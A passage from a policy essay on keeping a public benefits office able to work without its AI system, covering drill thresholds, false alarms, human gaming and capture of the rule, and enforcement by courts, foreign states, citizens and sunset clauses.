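The threshold has to be higher than 42 per cent because detection takes time. If capacity falls below the threshold just after a drill, the second bad result will arrive six months later. In the earlier example, capacity takes just over six months to fall from 50 to 42 per cent, which leaves about three weeks to publish the results and start recruiting.

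The rate of false alarms depends on how precise the drills are. Suppose each result typically misses the true figure by five percentage points, and an office has a steady capacity of 55 per cent. If one result below 50 were enough, the office would set off a false alarm in about half of all years. Requiring two in a row cuts that to about 7 per cent, but an office whose true capacity is 45 per cent then has a 29 per cent chance of not triggering the alarm at its first two drills. Since a false alarm leads only to some unnecessary recruitment, a threshold of 55 per cent might be better where delay would be dangerous.

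The office will also be tempted to game the rule, as Goodhart's law predicts. It could borrow caseworkers for the drill, so the auditor picks the staff. It could keep its capacity at 51 per cent, as EU governments kept their deficits near 3 per cent. A gradual response would help, such as slowing job cuts when capacity falls to 65 per cent and stopping them at 50. To guard against an error like Malawi's, the auditor would be allowed to start the recruitment early if an outage showed that the drills were too easy, but not to cancel it.

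Capture is harder to prevent. A government could appoint a friendly auditor or cut the audit budget until the drills stop, so a missed drill should count as a result below 40 per cent. The shared expiry date also guards against capture, because the legislature has to renew the trigger and the AI system together. If the trigger expired alone, a government that disliked it could let it lapse and keep the system.

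### When the one who must respond is closing the options

All this assumes that the government will obey its own rule. A government that wants caseworkers gone because they might refuse its orders would have a reason to ignore the drill results. Someone else would then have to enforce the rule, or the response would have to be automatic.

A court is a natural choice to enforce the response if the threshold is a number that an independent auditor has certified, because the judge doesn't have to decide how dangerous AI is. But courts need somebody to bring a case, and they depend on the government to comply. In 2004, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the finance ministers' decision to suspend proceedings against France and Germany over their budget deficits. It also held that it could not make the ministers adopt the Commission's recommendations, and they loosened the deficit rules the next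 year.

Foreign states can sometimes enforce limits on power that courts can't. When Yahya Jammeh refused to leave office after losing the Gambia's election in December 2016, neighbouring countries sent troops, and he went into exile the following January. That worked against a small country almost surrounded by Senegal, but it would not work against the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based. Foreign governments also have their own interests. For example, a state that sells AI to its neighbours may not want them to be able to stop using it.

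Citizens, employees, customers and lenders are harder to capture because there are so many of them, but this also makes it hard for them to act together. A published threshold can help by giving everyone the same moment to object. Presidential term limits work partly this way, and in Little and Meng's data most leaders who reached them left office. The limits don't explain all of these departures, since many of these leaders governed countries where staying on would have been unthinkable anyway. Term limits are also clearer than any AI indicator, because nobody can dispute how many years a president has served. And a threshold can't help employees strike if AI has already replaced them.

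A sunset clause, under which legal authority ends unless a legislature renews it, needs the least cooperation, because opponents of the AI system only have to block a vote. But legislatures often renew such powers out of habit. Congress set several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, but kept extending them until they lapsed in 2020. A government that controls the computers could also keep the system running illegally. To prevent that, an outside body could hold a digital key that the system needs every few months, but it might cause an outage by mistake.

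A sunset clause also works only if there is a usable fallback. In the fifth year of the example, the benefits office can process only 19 per cent of its claims by hand. Legislators would then renew the system whatever they thought of it, because letting it lapse would leave people with urgent claims unpaid. The vote therefore has to come while the office can still do without AI, such as after three years, when it could still process 37 per cent of its claims by hand.
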